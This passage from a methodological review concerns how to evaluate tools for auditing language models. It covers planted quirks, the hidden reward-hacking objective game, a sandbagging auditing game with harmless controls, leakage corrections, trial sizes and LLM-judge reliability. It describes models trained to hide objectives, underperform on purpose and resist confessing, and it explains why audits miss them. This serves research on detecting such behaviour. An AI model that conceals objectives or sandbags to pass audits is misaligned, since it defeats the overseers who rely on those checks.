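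The quirk was even harder to read when the researchers planted it by training a fresh model of a different family on the answers of a model that already had it. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the original models but only 16.3% of the time in these students, although both kinds of model showed it about equally often. Mixing in unrelated data, the remedy that Cywiński and colleagues had used, had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, it made the quirk much harder to find in two, much easier in two, and made little difference in four. The researchers used a lower proportion of unrelated data than Cywiński and colleagues had, a one-to-one mix, so this doesn't show that the remedy failed.

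SAE readings were too noisy to use in the main results. The team took the latents whose activity had risen most relative to the original model on 50 general prompts, and counted the share whose labels related to the quirk. To estimate the share expected by chance, they applied each quirk's judge to models with a different quirk. Only one of twelve models exceeded that level, with a share of 0.062 against 0.057. On prompts about military matters, all five submarine models they tested exceeded it, but choosing those prompts requires already knowing the quirk's general subject. The experiment used one public dictionary at one layer of a small model, so it is only modest evidence about SAEs in general. Its results fit those of AuditBench and *Pando*, where SAEs also added little.

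The Lottery experiments don't compare white-box methods with a strong black-box baseline. Their black-box check, meant to confirm that the quirks weren't obvious, gave an investigator the models' answers to 20 prompts unrelated to the quirks. An investigator that could choose its own questions would have found the quirks more easily. For example, one version of the submarine model mentioned submarines in about 80% of its answers to military questions.

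The training method can also favour black-box methods. In AuditBench, the helper model's plain-text prompts succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models trained on documents, and Sheshadri and colleagues connect this with the training format. Such a model was trained on thousands of pages describing its own behaviour, and prompting it to continue plain text encourages it to produce another. A model that developed bad behaviour by accident would have no such pages to reproduce. On the hardest targets, which were trained on demonstrations and given the stronger training against confession, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the twelve did worse.

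Even with the same training recipe, which tool helps can depend on the planted behaviour. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), all three white-box tools tested improved on black-box access for models with a planted racial bias, while steering made a planted age bias harder to recover. A claim that white-box or black-box methods are better at finding secrets therefore needs evidence from several behaviours, each planted in several ways. Szablewski and colleagues recommend including student models trained on another model's answers, because they take little compute to make and are hard to interpret.

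### Correcting for lucky guesses

An investigator can name the right secret without finding any evidence of it. It may guess, the task description may reveal the answer, or the tool may suggest the same answer for every model. Researchers call this leakage. They can measure it by repeating the whole investigation on a control model that lacks the secret, with the same investigator, instructions, tool, queries and number of guesses. The leakage rate, $g$, is the share of control runs in which the investigator still names the secret.

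Suppose that an investigation truly uncovers the secret in a share $d$ of runs, and that in the others the investigator is right by luck at the rate $g$. The observed success rate is then

$$r = d + (1-d)\,g, \qquad\text{so}\qquad d=\frac{r-g}{1-g}.$$

The following numbers are invented.

| Method | Success on the model with the secret | Success on the control | Corrected success |
|---|---|---|---|
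| One direct question | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Many varied prompts | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| SAE latent descriptions | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The SAE has the highest raw score, but its descriptions lead the investigator to the right answer half the time even when there is nothing to find. This could happen if the dictionary has many latents about politics and the secret is a political bias. After correcting for this leakage, the varied prompts do better than the SAE. Each method needs its own control, because measuring leakage only for the direct question and subtracting it from every score would have kept the SAE on top.

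The same correction, with 50% as the rate of lucky guesses, lowers the gender results from 87% to 74% for the SAE descriptions, from 95% to 91% for the supplied opening, and from 66% to 32% for the logit lens. Cywiński and colleagues ran a partial control that supports the 50% figure. On ordinary requests, they kept the secret-keeper's replies but took the SAE descriptions from the model as it was before training, and the investigator's success fell from 85% to 50%. In the word game, readings from the untrained model lowered success from 42% with no readings to between 9% and 30%. Subtracting the control's score there would exaggerate how much the real readings revealed, because part of the gap comes from the harm done by the irrelevant readings.

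Leakage grows quickly with the number of guesses. If ten independent guesses each had a 5% chance of being right by luck, the chance of at least one being right would be about 40%, since $1-0.95^{10}\approx0.40$. AuditBench allows ten guesses, and some of its behaviours, such as flattery, are among the first things anyone would suspect of a chatbot. As a control that needs no further runs, researchers can check the ten guesses the investigator made about each model against the secrets of all the other models. Szablewski and colleagues did something similar when they applied one quirk's judge to models with another quirk.

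This works less well when the behaviours resemble each other. If one model flatters its users and another agrees with their mistakes, a correct report on the first may also seem correct for the second. Another possible control is the model from before the secret was added, but it differs in more than the secret, because any narrow training can leave traces in the activations. The best control has had the same amount and kind of training with a different secret, or with none.

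The formula assumes that the investigator guesses equally well whether or not the model has a secret. A clue too vague to count as discovery may still narrow the guesses, which makes $d$ too high as a measure of secrets uncovered, while a misleading clue may make it too low. The correction also doesn't account for false alarms. In AuditBench the investigator must name ten behaviours, so it can't report that it found nothing, and steering towards honesty often made the targets admit to faults they didn't have. Someone auditing a real model doesn't know whether there is a secret. To test a method for that job, researchers should mix controls among the targets, let the investigator answer "none", and count how often it accuses a control.

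## Comparing human auditors by time, access and blinding

Researchers can give an automated investigator one more tool, run it again from scratch and attribute any change to the tool. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested three tools that read activations this way and found that none helped a language model predict another model's behaviour better than transcripts alone did. Human auditors are harder to compare because they differ in skill, need hours or days for each audit, and can't audit the same model afresh once they know its secret.

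### The hidden-objective game

In 2025, Marks's team trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and had four teams of people look for it blind, without knowing what it was. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means exploiting how a model's answers are scored instead of doing what its developers want. Marks's team reported that three of the four teams found it.

This is good evidence that people can uncover a planted objective, but weak evidence of how often they would. If the four teams were a random sample of similar teams, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from 19% to 99%. The game had more influence on methods. Marks's team introduced having a model write the user's side of the conversation, a technique that later did well in AuditBench. Nanda told Marks that the game was part of why he became interested in debugging tasks as tests of interpretability.

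### Searching the training data by meaning

One baseline from the game was semantic search of the training data. A program computes an embedding of every training document and of the auditor's query, then returns the documents whose embeddings are closest to the query's. A search for "chatbots that try to please their graders" can find a document about gaming an evaluation even if the two share no words. The method requires the training data but not the model's activations or an SAE.

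Marks took this as a sign that interpretability is less needed, because training data had proved easier to understand without it than he had realised. That reasoning is sound for auditors who have the training data, such as a company's own staff. It is weaker for people auditing a model whose weights are public but whose training data isn't, because they can train an SAE on ordinary text but have no relevant data to search. Semantic search also requires the auditor to think of a query. An auditor who never suspects reward hacking may not search for it, whereas a list of unusually active latents might suggest it. An experiment in which both groups can search the data and only one has the SAE could test whether this would happen often enough to matter.

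### Why a few teams can't isolate a tool

Suppose that the three successful teams in such a game had an SAE and the unsuccessful team didn't. This is the pattern most favourable to the SAE that one failure in four could produce. If the SAE made no difference, the failure would have been equally likely to fall on any of the four teams. The probability that it fell on the one without the SAE is

$$p=\frac{\binom{3}{3}\binom{1}{0}}{\binom{4}{3}}=\frac14.$$

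A useless tool would therefore produce this result a quarter of the time. With $n$ teams in each group, the most extreme result is that every team with the tool succeeds and every team without it fails. Chance produces that with probability $1/\binom{2n}{n}$, which is 1/20 for three teams per group and 1/70 for four. Counting the opposite extreme too doubles these probabilities, so even a perfect result needs eight teams, four per group, to fall below the usual threshold of 0.05.

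More teams wouldn't help if the groups differed in more than the method being tested. Organisers often bundle access, so a team with the model's weights also gets its training data, and a team without them can only chat with the model. If the better-equipped teams win, the cause might be the SAE, semantic search, fine-tuning or the freedom to write the start of the model's replies. It might also be skill, since one member who has trained reward-hacking models before could decide the outcome for a whole team.

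### Harmless models among the suspects

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could spot models that conceal how capable they are, which is called sandbagging. Unlike the earlier game run by Marks's team, it included harmless models. The organisers gave one team of auditors five models, two of which deliberately scored below their ability on some tests. The other three were harmless, though the organisers had given two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to see whether the auditors would raise false alarms.

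The auditors had 160 person-hours for phase one, in which they could read transcripts, try different prompts and train probes. In phase two, they had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models. They reported how confident they were that each model was sandbagging. An answer counted as correct if the confidence was at least 90% for a sandbagging model or at most 50% for a harmless one.

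| Model | Sandbagging? | Confidence after phase one | Confidence after phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | yes | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | yes | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | no | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | no | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | no | 95% | 95% |

The auditors got one model right in phase one and two in phase two. The AUROC computed from these figures is 0.33 after phase one and 0.58 after phase two, so they were never much better than guessing at telling the two kinds of model apart. Both numbers are very rough because they come from only six pairs of models.

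Yew is the best example of why an auditing game should include harmless models. It was a copy of a small model that the auditors already had as a trusted reference, with added layers that did nothing except make it look larger. The auditors expected a larger model to do better, so they mistook its ordinary errors for sandbagging. If all five models had been sandbagging, the same suspicion would have been correct and would have looked like skill.

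Between the phases, the auditors gained permission to fine-tune, but they also gained 80 hours and had already spent 160 on the same models. The researchers reasonably kept the phase-one results secret until the end, but the improvement still can't be credited to fine-tuning alone. Time also limited the auditors, who never fine-tuned Yew, or Oak on the one task where it was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues later found that doing so would probably have corrected both answers, bringing the total to four correct out of five.

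The auditors' trust in their tools also mattered. In phase one, deception probes gave Cedar high scores on many tasks, but the auditors weren't sure what the probes were detecting and mostly disregarded them. A trial with people measures the combined effect of a tool and its users' willingness to believe it. That is the right measure for deciding whether to give an audit team the tool, but not for determining whether the activations contain the information.

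### What the sparse autoencoders found afterwards

The auditors didn't use SAEs during the game because training one for each model would have taken too long. After the answers were revealed, the researchers tried a public SAE on Cedar and Oak, two models fine-tuned from Llama 3.3 70B. Some of the most active latents were labelled as programming errors, hedging and refusal, which an auditor might have found suspicious.

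However, the original Llama model's most active latent on the same tests was also labelled as refusing a request, although the model hadn't refused anything. An auditor who saw that in an unknown model might have wrongly flagged it. The researchers couldn't measure how often this would happen, because the SAE didn't fit Yew or the other two harmless models. One of the more telling latents also stood out mainly when compared with versions of the model that the auditors didn't have. The researchers disagreed about whether SAEs would have helped, and they warn that success by people who already know the answers is not strong evidence that blinded auditors would have succeeded. The hindsight test also lacked the controls that had caused the auditors to fail in the real one.

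### A trial that could isolate the tool

To credit a result to an SAE, organisers would have to run something closer to a medical trial than to a contest. The table lists the requirements for such a trial.

| Requirement | What could otherwise explain the result |
|---|---|
| Random assignment of auditors to have the tool or not | Better auditors may have chosen it or received it |
| Equal hours, including time spent learning the tool | One group may simply have worked longer |
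| Identical access apart from the tool | Training data, weights or better prompting may have made the difference |
| Some models with nothing planted in them | Lucky guesses count as discoveries and false alarms go unnoticed |
| Correct answers and marking rules written down beforehand | Graders may stretch the rules to fit a nearly correct report |
| Graders who don't know which group wrote a report | Graders may favour the tool they hope will win |

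The group without the SAE should have the strongest alternative tools, including semantic search if the other group can see the training data. Both groups also need the same AI assistants, since an auditor with a better assistant can run more black-box queries in the same time.

Learning time is the requirement that people are most likely to dispute. In the user study for *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), each session lasted two hours. The researchers used most of it to review SAEs, teach their tool and let the participant practise, and left 30 minutes for exploring the model they had chosen for the test. Suppose a tool takes $h$ hours to learn and then lets an auditor work $s$ times as fast. In an audit of $H$ hours, the tool pays off when $s(H-h)>H$, or

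$$H>\frac{s\,h}{s-1}.$$

If, hypothetically, a tool takes 10 hours to learn and then speeds up auditing by a factor of 1.5, it only helps in audits longer than 30 hours. It would do worse than the baseline in a 20-hour trial and better in a 40-hour one. An organisation that audits models every month spends the learning time only once, as with the compute for training an SAE. A fair report therefore lists learning hours separately, so that readers can divide them by the number of audits they expect to do. Preparation time should be listed separately too. Taylor and colleagues started the clock when the auditors received the models, and gave them unlimited time beforehand to develop and check their methods.

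### Who should not know what

Auditors shouldn't know which models have something planted in them, and this is easy to reveal by accident. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), where the auditor was a language model, the researchers made sure that a flawed model answered every query in the same form as its clean counterpart, and checked this for all 32 models before starting. They also logged every query and looked for attempts to inspect the model's files instead of questioning it. With human auditors, the equivalent is to give clean and altered models the same kind of file names, documentation and response times.

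Taylor and colleagues first ran a complete trial game, partly to find leaks between the people who built the models and the people who audited them. They also barred the auditors from comparing the five models with one another, because someone auditing a real model wouldn't have four others from the same source.

Auditors will know whether they have an SAE, but organisers can keep graders from finding out. A grader can tell which group an auditor was in if the report cites a latent. To avoid this, auditors can submit a one-sentence conclusion separately from their evidence, and the grader can compare only the conclusion with the answer fixed in advance. In the sandbagging game, the same referee reviewed how the models were made and judged how convincing the evidence was. This probably did little harm because the main results were numbers, but it would matter in a game where teams describe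 a hidden objective in their own words.

Whoever teaches the tool can also affect the result. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop in which thirteen philosophy students learned to use the logit lens. Several said they trusted it because of their contact with the people running the workshop, not because of anything in its output. An enthusiastic inventor who trains only the SAE group could therefore make those auditors work harder or believe more of what they see. The same instructor should train both groups for the same number of hours, teaching black-box methods to the group without SAEs.

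A study could also give a third group a sham tool, such as an SAE with its labels shuffled among the latents. If the sham group did as well as the SAE group, the benefit would have come from having more to think about, not from the labels. But a sham tool can mislead its users, so beating the sham group is weaker evidence than beating the group with no tool.

The scoring rule can distort the answers too. The auditors in the sandbagging game needed at least 90% confidence to get credit for catching a model, and the researchers think they probably exaggerated their confidence to improve their chances of winning. A better rule charges each auditor a penalty of $(c-y)^2$, where $c$ is the stated confidence and $y$ is 1 if the model has something planted in it and 0 if not. Someone who is really 70% sure expects a penalty of

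$$0.7\,(1-c)^2+0.3\,c^2,$$

which is 0.21 for stating 70% and 0.25 for stating 90%. Honesty gives the lowest expected penalty at every level of confidence.

### How many auditors a trial needs

Suppose that 40% of auditors find a planted objective without an SAE, and the organisers want to be able to detect an improvement to 70%. They accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference when there is none and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The standard approximation for the number of auditors in each group is

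$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}=\frac{7.84\times(0.24+0.21)}{0.09}\approx 39.2,$$

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the values that correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The trial therefore needs 40 auditors per group, or 80 in all, each auditing one model. An exact test like the one for four teams needs closer to 50 per group. At 20 hours each, the 80 auditors would work 1,600 hours, compared with 240 for both phases of the sandbagging game.

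An improvement of 30 percentage points is also optimistic. The most successful tool in AuditBench raised the automated investigator's success rate from 35.5% to 58.0%. Detecting the same gain among human auditors would take 74 per group, and detecting a rise from 40% to 50% would take 385.

Organisers can recruit fewer people by having each of them audit several models. But a skilled auditor tends to do well on all of them, so the extra audits add less information than audits by new people would. If the correlation between two results from the same auditor is $\rho$, then $m$ audits by one person are worth about

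$$\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

audits by different people. With $\rho=0.3$, four audits are worth 2.1. The trial above would then need 19 auditors per group instead of 40, but the total time would rise from 1,600 hours to 3,040. This makes sense when qualified auditors are scarcer than hours. It also lets the organisers use a variety of planted objectives, without which the result would hold for only one of them.

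Even studies that are large for this field produce wide confidence intervals. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), 25 people made 104 audits of 22 research records, and the 95% interval for their AUROC ran from 0.37 to 0.77. That interval is for a single set of auditing conditions, and the difference between two groups of that size would be even more uncertain.

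### Letting each auditor work both ways

In a crossover trial, every auditor works once with the tool and once without it, on different models. Each auditor is compared with themselves, so differences in skill largely cancel. If the correlation between an auditor's two scores is $\rho$, a crossover needs about $(1-\rho)/2$ times as many people as a trial with separate groups. With $\rho=0.3$, that is 28 auditors instead of 80, and 1,120 hours instead of 1,600.

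People usually do better on their second audit, whatever tool they have. To correct for this, half the auditors start with the tool and half start without it. Let $\tau$ be the tool's effect and $\pi$ the improvement from practice. The average score on the first audit minus the average on the second is

$$d_1=\tau-\pi \quad\text{for those who start with the tool},\qquad d_2=-\tau-\pi \quad\text{for those who start without it}.$$

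Half the difference, $(d_1-d_2)/2$, equals $\tau$, so the practice effect cancels. The organisers also have to use each model equally often with and without the tool, or a difference in difficulty between the models will look like an effect of the tool.

Anything the tool itself teaches auditors doesn't cancel out. An auditor who has used an SAE may have learnt that planted objectives often show up in how a model treats its graders, and may then look for this by chatting with the next model. If this raises the second score by $\lambda$, the estimate becomes $\tau-\lambda/2$. For example, if the tool's effect were 20 points and 10 points carried over, the estimate would be 15 points. The trial can also overestimate the effect if auditors come to depend on the SAE and do worse without it. A longer break between audits won't make them forget what they learnt, so a crossover suits tools that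 produce a quick reading better than tools that change how people think.

Lincroft and colleagues used separate groups for this reason. Their tool, PatchLens, lets people without research training use the logit lens and copy activations from one prompt's run into another's to see whether the answer changes. They randomly assigned 61 such people to PatchLens or to Transformer Explainer, a widely used program that teaches how language models are built, and then tested what the participants had learned about how a model produces text. The comparison of test scores was inconclusive, and the researchers did not claim that PatchLens was better or that the two tools were equally good.

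The groups differed more clearly in what they did. Of the 32 participants with PatchLens, 21 wrote their own prompts, compared with 1 of the 29 with Transformer Explainer, and the PatchLens group also found the work less mentally demanding. Neither result shows that interpretability tools help people audit a model, since nobody in the trial was looking for anything hidden. A higher test score could not have been credited to the logit lens either, because the tools also differed in their lessons and in the size of the models they ran. The researchers acknowledge that they had no existing tool with matching content to compare against. Organisers of an auditing trial can make a matched comparison more easily, because they can build the comparison tool themselves by removing the SAE from a copy of the full tool.

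## Judging whether a measured difference is real

A trial with human auditors needs dozens of people because each audit gives only one yes-or-no result. Detection and steering benchmarks score hundreds or thousands of texts, but the gaps between methods are often so small that chance could explain them.

### The uncertainty of one AUROC

A different sample of test examples would have given a slightly different AUROC. The standard error is the typical size of that variation. Hanley and McNeil published a widely used approximation in 1982. As *Confidence intervals for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (2018) gives it, without a small term for tied scores, it is

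$$\mathrm{SE}^2=\frac{\theta(1-\theta)+(n_+-1)(Q_1-\theta^2)+(n_--1)(Q_2-\theta^2)}{(n_+-1)(n_--1)},\qquad Q_1=\frac{\theta}{2-\theta},\quad Q_2=\frac{2\theta^2}{1+\theta}.$$

Here $\theta$ is the measured AUROC, and $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of positive and negative examples. $Q_1$ estimates the chance that two random positives both score above one random negative, and $Q_2$ the chance that one random positive scores above two random negatives. For an AUROC of 0.90 on 50 positives and 50 negatives,

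$$\mathrm{SE}^2=\frac{0.09+49\times0.0082+49\times0.0426}{49^2}\approx0.00107,\qquad \mathrm{SE}\approx0.033.$$

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.84 to 0.96. If a rival scores 0.92 on another test set of the same size, the standard error of the difference is about 0.045, more than twice the 0.02 gap. With separate test sets, a gap of 0.02 needs about 1,000 positives and 1,000 negatives in each set to reach the usual significance threshold.

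Testing both methods on the same examples helps, because an unusually hard example tends to lower both scores. If the errors of the two AUROCs have a correlation of $r$, the standard error of the difference is

$$\mathrm{SE}\,\sqrt{2(1-r)}.$$

With a correlation of $r=0.8$, the uncertainty in the difference falls from about 0.045 to 0.02, which is still as large as the gap. *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026) describes how DeLong's test estimates this correlation from the shared examples.

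Kantamneni and colleagues had at least 100 test examples per dataset and 1,945 on average. At an AUROC of 0.90 with balanced classes, the standard error is 0.033 with 100 examples, 0.007 with 1,945, and 0.019 with the 300 in each of their distribution-shift tests. A loss of 0.02 on one shifted dataset would therefore be weak evidence of a real difference, but the "living room" latent's fall from 0.99 to 0.64 is far too large to be chance.

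### Pairing over many datasets

Most claims about a method concern tasks in general, so the dataset is the unit that matters. Let $d_i$ be the SAE probe's AUROC minus the dense probe's on dataset $i$. Suppose, with invented numbers, that scores vary across 113 datasets with a standard deviation of 0.10, because some tasks are much harder than others, but the differences $d_i$ vary by only 0.03. If we ignored the pairing, the standard error of the average difference would be

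$$0.10\times\sqrt{2/113}\approx0.013.$$

With pairing it is $0.03/\sqrt{113}\approx0.003$, so an average gap of 0.01 would be clear.

A bootstrap gives an interval without assuming that the differences follow a normal distribution. A program draws 113 datasets at random from the 113, with replacement, averages their differences and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the averages forms the interval. Resampling the test examples inside each dataset instead would show how the methods compare on these 113 tasks, but would give little evidence about how they compare on other tasks.

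Even 113 datasets may provide less evidence than 113 independent ones would, because some are closely related. In Kantamneni and colleagues' collection, 21 datasets involve detecting whether a text contains a particular phrase, and three are about New York boroughs. If a method does well on one phrase, it will probably do well on the others. Resampling whole groups of related datasets in the bootstrap accounts for this and usually widens the confidence interval.

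### Average scores and win rates

In the following invented results, the SAE probe wins on four of five datasets but has the lower average.

| Dataset | Dense probe | SAE probe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.91 | +0.01 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.86 | +0.01 |
| C | 0.93 | 0.94 | +0.01 |
| D | 0.88 | 0.89 | +0.01 |
| E | 0.94 | 0.80 | −0.14 |
| Average | 0.90 | 0.88 | −0.02 |

The 80% win rate supports the claim that the SAE probe is slightly better on most tasks. The average supports choosing the dense probe if one method must be used for everything. Neither supports adding the SAE probe to the toolkit, because that depends on whether a researcher could have told from validation data not to use it on dataset E.

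Five datasets are too few to support either claim. If the two methods were equally good, the SAE probe would still win on at least four of the five 19% of the time, and a bootstrap interval for the average difference runs from −0.08 to +0.01. A win rate also counts a lead of 0.001 as a full win, so it is better to report how many wins and losses are larger than the noise on the dataset where they occur.

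### Training seeds and sampled concepts

Confidence intervals usually leave out some of the variation. If a team trains one SAE of each design, the gap between them may come from the random starting weights. Chanin cites a study by Paulo and Belrose, which found that only about 30% of latents recur after retraining the same SAE with a different seed.

Chanin's thresholds for a credible difference cover noise in the evaluation itself. If $s$ is the standard deviation of his five repeated scores for one SAE, the gap between two single scores must exceed

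$$2.78\times\sqrt2\times s\approx3.93\,s,$$

where 2.78 is the value that a 95% test requires when five runs are the only basis for estimating $s$. These runs don't include variation between training seeds, so a comparison of two designs needs several trained SAEs of each.

In steering benchmarks, scores also vary between concepts. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 steering methods on two Gemma models, using 500 concepts for metrics that take little compute, 50 for the other metrics, and 20 for full fine-tuning. If the standard deviation between concepts were 0.5 (an invented figure), the standard errors would be 0.02, 0.07 and 0.11. The fine-tuned model is therefore best compared with the other methods on the same 20 concepts.

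More concepts don't reduce the variation between seeds. With $C$ concepts and $S$ training seeds, roughly,

$$\mathrm{SE}^2=\frac{\sigma_{\text{concept}}^2}{C}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}{S}.$$

If $\sigma_{\text{concept}}=0.5$, $C=500$ and $\sigma_{\text{seed}}=0.03$ (also invented values), the standard error with one seed is 0.037, but a bootstrap over concepts would give 0.022. With three seeds, the standard error is 0.028.

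### Checking a language-model judge against people

A judge's mistakes can distort steering and auditing scores however many texts it rates. Researchers usually check a judge by having people rate some of the same texts. Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, rated 1,200 texts from prompted, fine-tuned and steered models without knowing where each came from. Their judge used scales adapted from AxBench. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa,

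$$\kappa=1-\frac{\text{average gap between the judge's and the person's ratings}}{\text{average gap expected by chance}},$$

which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance.

| Rating (0 to 2) | Same score | Off by 1 | Off by 2 | $\kappa$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | 992 | 141 | 55 | 0.78 |
| Fluency | 1,004 | 169 | 15 | 0.62 |
| Instruction | 817 | 326 | 45 | 0.46 |

The judge agreed with people slightly more often on fluency than on the concept, but its kappa for fluency is lower because most texts had similar fluency scores, which made chance agreement more likely. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found the same problem with 21 judges on a common benchmark, where kappa was 33 to 41 points below raw agreement. Reporting only raw agreement therefore makes a judge look better than it is.

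The low agreement on instructions came from 176 cases in which people gave 1 and the judge gave 2, mostly because the text merely elaborated on the prompt. For instance, a model asked to explain a belief defined the word "belief". A judge that scores such answers too highly favours any method that tends to produce them. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) checked a judge on 100 texts and found 99% agreement on sentiment but only 55% on texts with a middling fluency score, a range where steered texts often fall.

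Yang and colleagues report a smaller check of AxBench's judge, in which five people each rated 30 texts. The correlation was 0.57 between people and 0.58 between the judge and people, so the judge agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other. But the correlation doesn't show whether the judge is lenient, because adding a point to all of its ratings would leave the correlation unchanged.

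### Whether the judge favours one method

A judge that is equally lenient towards every method doesn't change the ranking. To find out whether a judge favours one method, researchers can average the judge's rating minus the human rating for each method and compare the averages. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) did this for model families, using raters who didn't know which model had produced each output, and found that the judge's ratings were closer to people's on Claude's outputs than on GPT's.

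This check needs more texts than researchers usually rate. In Macocco and colleagues' data, the typical gap between judge and person on the concept rating was about 0.55 points. With 30 texts for each of two methods, the standard error of the judge's favouritism is

$$0.55\times\sqrt{2/30}\approx0.14,$$

so the check could easily miss a bias of 0.2 points. With 300 texts each, the standard error is 0.045. The student trial by Jørgensen and Hansen was small, so it could have missed a moderate bias.

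Some apparent judging errors don't affect the overall score. Jørgensen and Hansen list four answers whose concept rating of 0 they consider wrong. Three of these answers also got 0 for fluency or for following the instruction, so their overall score, a harmonic mean, would have been 0 anyway. In the fourth, a "cavalry" latent led the model to write about a horse being ready to eat, and a concept rating of 1 would have raised the overall score from 0 to 1. Such errors matter more when researchers compare concept ratings alone, as Jørgensen and Hansen did to show that their labels were correct.

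Another risk is that the same language model both writes and grades, which *MetaSteer* notes is common in steering research. Jørgensen and Hansen had GPT-4o-mini write the prompts for their prompting baseline, and a model from the same family rated the answers. Gemma wrote the answers, so any advantage would be indirect, but nobody seems to have measured it. Adding a second judge from another company is a simple way to test for it. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026), two judges agreed on only 59% of 7,200 individual comparisons ($\kappa=0.39$), yet they gave the main method almost identical scores (15.25% and 15.42%). For all but one type of steering direction, they also agreed on whether the researchers' correction helped. Judges can therefore rank methods similarly even when they often disagree about single texts, provided their errors don't depend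 on the method.

A judge can also appear to favour its own developer's models when it doesn't. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) had three judges score about 450 transcripts from safety tests. The Claude judge rated Claude models 0.34 points higher than others, but the judges from OpenAI and Google gave them nearly the same lead, so the measured bias was 0.01.

*K-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on scientific requests, hid which model wrote each answer by removing model names from everything its three judges saw. It also withheld the price per token, which would have revealed the vendor. Steered texts can still reveal the method, because strongly steered models often repeat themselves. Macocco and colleagues found that the number of distinct words divided by the total number of words tracked fluency better than the usual measure of how predictable a text is. This ratio doesn't depend on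 a judge's taste in style, so it is a useful check on the judges' ratings.

In an auditing study, the judge decides whether a report names the hidden behaviour. Suppose it accepts a share $a$ of correct reports and a share $b$ of wrong ones. If it accepts a share $p$ overall, the true success rate is

$$\frac{p-b}{a-b}.$$

In a hypothetical example, a judge accepts 95% of correct reports from either of two tools. It also accepts 10% of tool A's wrong reports, which are specific, and 25% of tool B's, which are vague. If the judged success rates are 58% for A and 55% for B, correcting for these errors gives true rates of 56% and 43%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) develops this kind of correction, with confidence intervals that account for the limited number of human labels. The error rates should be measured separately on each tool's reports, or the correction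 will miss the judge's bias toward tool B.

Averaging repeated ratings doesn't remove a judge's bias. *How to train your model organism* averages three runs of the judge and three of the auditor for each model, which reduces chance variation in both. But Norman and colleagues found two judges that gave nearly the same scores when asked again and were still strongly biased by the order of the answers.

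A comparison should also report how many scores are missing for each method. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), Claude Opus 5 declined to rate 126 of 893 audit transcripts, mostly about cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, while GPT-5.6 Sol declined 9. If one auditing tool led to more such transcripts than another, dropping the unrated ones would mean comparing the tools on different kinds of cases.

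### Showing that two methods are equally good

A difference that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that two methods are equal, because a small test can miss a real difference. To show equality, researchers choose a margin $\delta$, the largest gap that wouldn't matter to a user, before they see the results. They can call the methods equally good if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between $-\delta$ and $\delta$. This keeps the risk of falsely claiming equality at 5%.

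| SAE probe minus dense probe | Standard error | 90% interval | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.005 | 0.004 | −0.012 to 0.002 | Equally good within the margin |
| 0.000 | 0.030 | −0.049 to 0.049 | Undecided |
| −0.015 | 0.004 | −0.022 to −0.008 | SAE probe worse, perhaps by more than the margin |

The equivalence margin $\delta$ should depend on how the probe will be used. An AUC difference of 0.02 is large near the top of the scale, since a fall from 0.999 to 0.979 means 21 times as many misranked pairs. If the methods are truly equal, an 80% chance of showing equivalence requires a standard error of at most $\delta/2.93$. With $\delta=0.02$ and a standard deviation of 0.03 in the differences across datasets, that takes 20 datasets. If the claim is only that the SAE probe is no worse, the lower end of the confidence interval for its score minus the baseline's has to be above $-\delta$,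 and the upper end doesn't matter.

Two methods that tie on one score may differ on another. Yang and colleagues note that some activation steering methods beat prompting on existing benchmarks. But when they also measured damage to fluency, knowledge, reasoning and safety, they found on both models that any activation method with a stronger effect than prompting also did more damage.

When an interpretable method really ties with a baseline, it is the better choice if somebody will use the explanation, for example to remove a misleading latent before a detector is deployed, and if the method doesn't need much more compute or time. It isn't the better choice if a numerical rule picks the latents and nobody reads them. If the baseline is word counts, a tie is a reason to choose the word counts, because they are even easier to read. The explanation also has to be right. Kantamneni and colleagues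 found a latent that detected Italian places with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Anyone relying on that description would have understood the detector less well than someone using a probe they knew they couldn't interpret.

### Testing whether two methods make different errors

A method that only matches the baseline, or even does worse, can still help if it fails on different examples. Suppose a dense probe and an SAE probe classify the same 1,000 prompts, with these invented results.

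| | SAE probe right | SAE probe wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dense probe right | 930 | 30 |
| Dense probe wrong | 10 | 30 |

McNemar's test uses only the 40 prompts on which one probe is right and the other wrong. If the probes were equally accurate, these prompts would split about evenly. The dense probe is right on 30 of them and the other probe on 10, a difference of $(30-10)/\sqrt{40}\approx3.2$ standard errors, which is strong evidence that the dense probe is better.

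A perfect rule for choosing between the SAE probe and the dense probe would reduce the dense probe's errors from 40 to 30, because both probes get the same 30 examples wrong. Real rules do worse, because nobody knows in advance which probe is right on a given example. If the errors were unrelated, the probes would share only two or three of them, since $0.04\times0.06\times1{,}000=2.4$.

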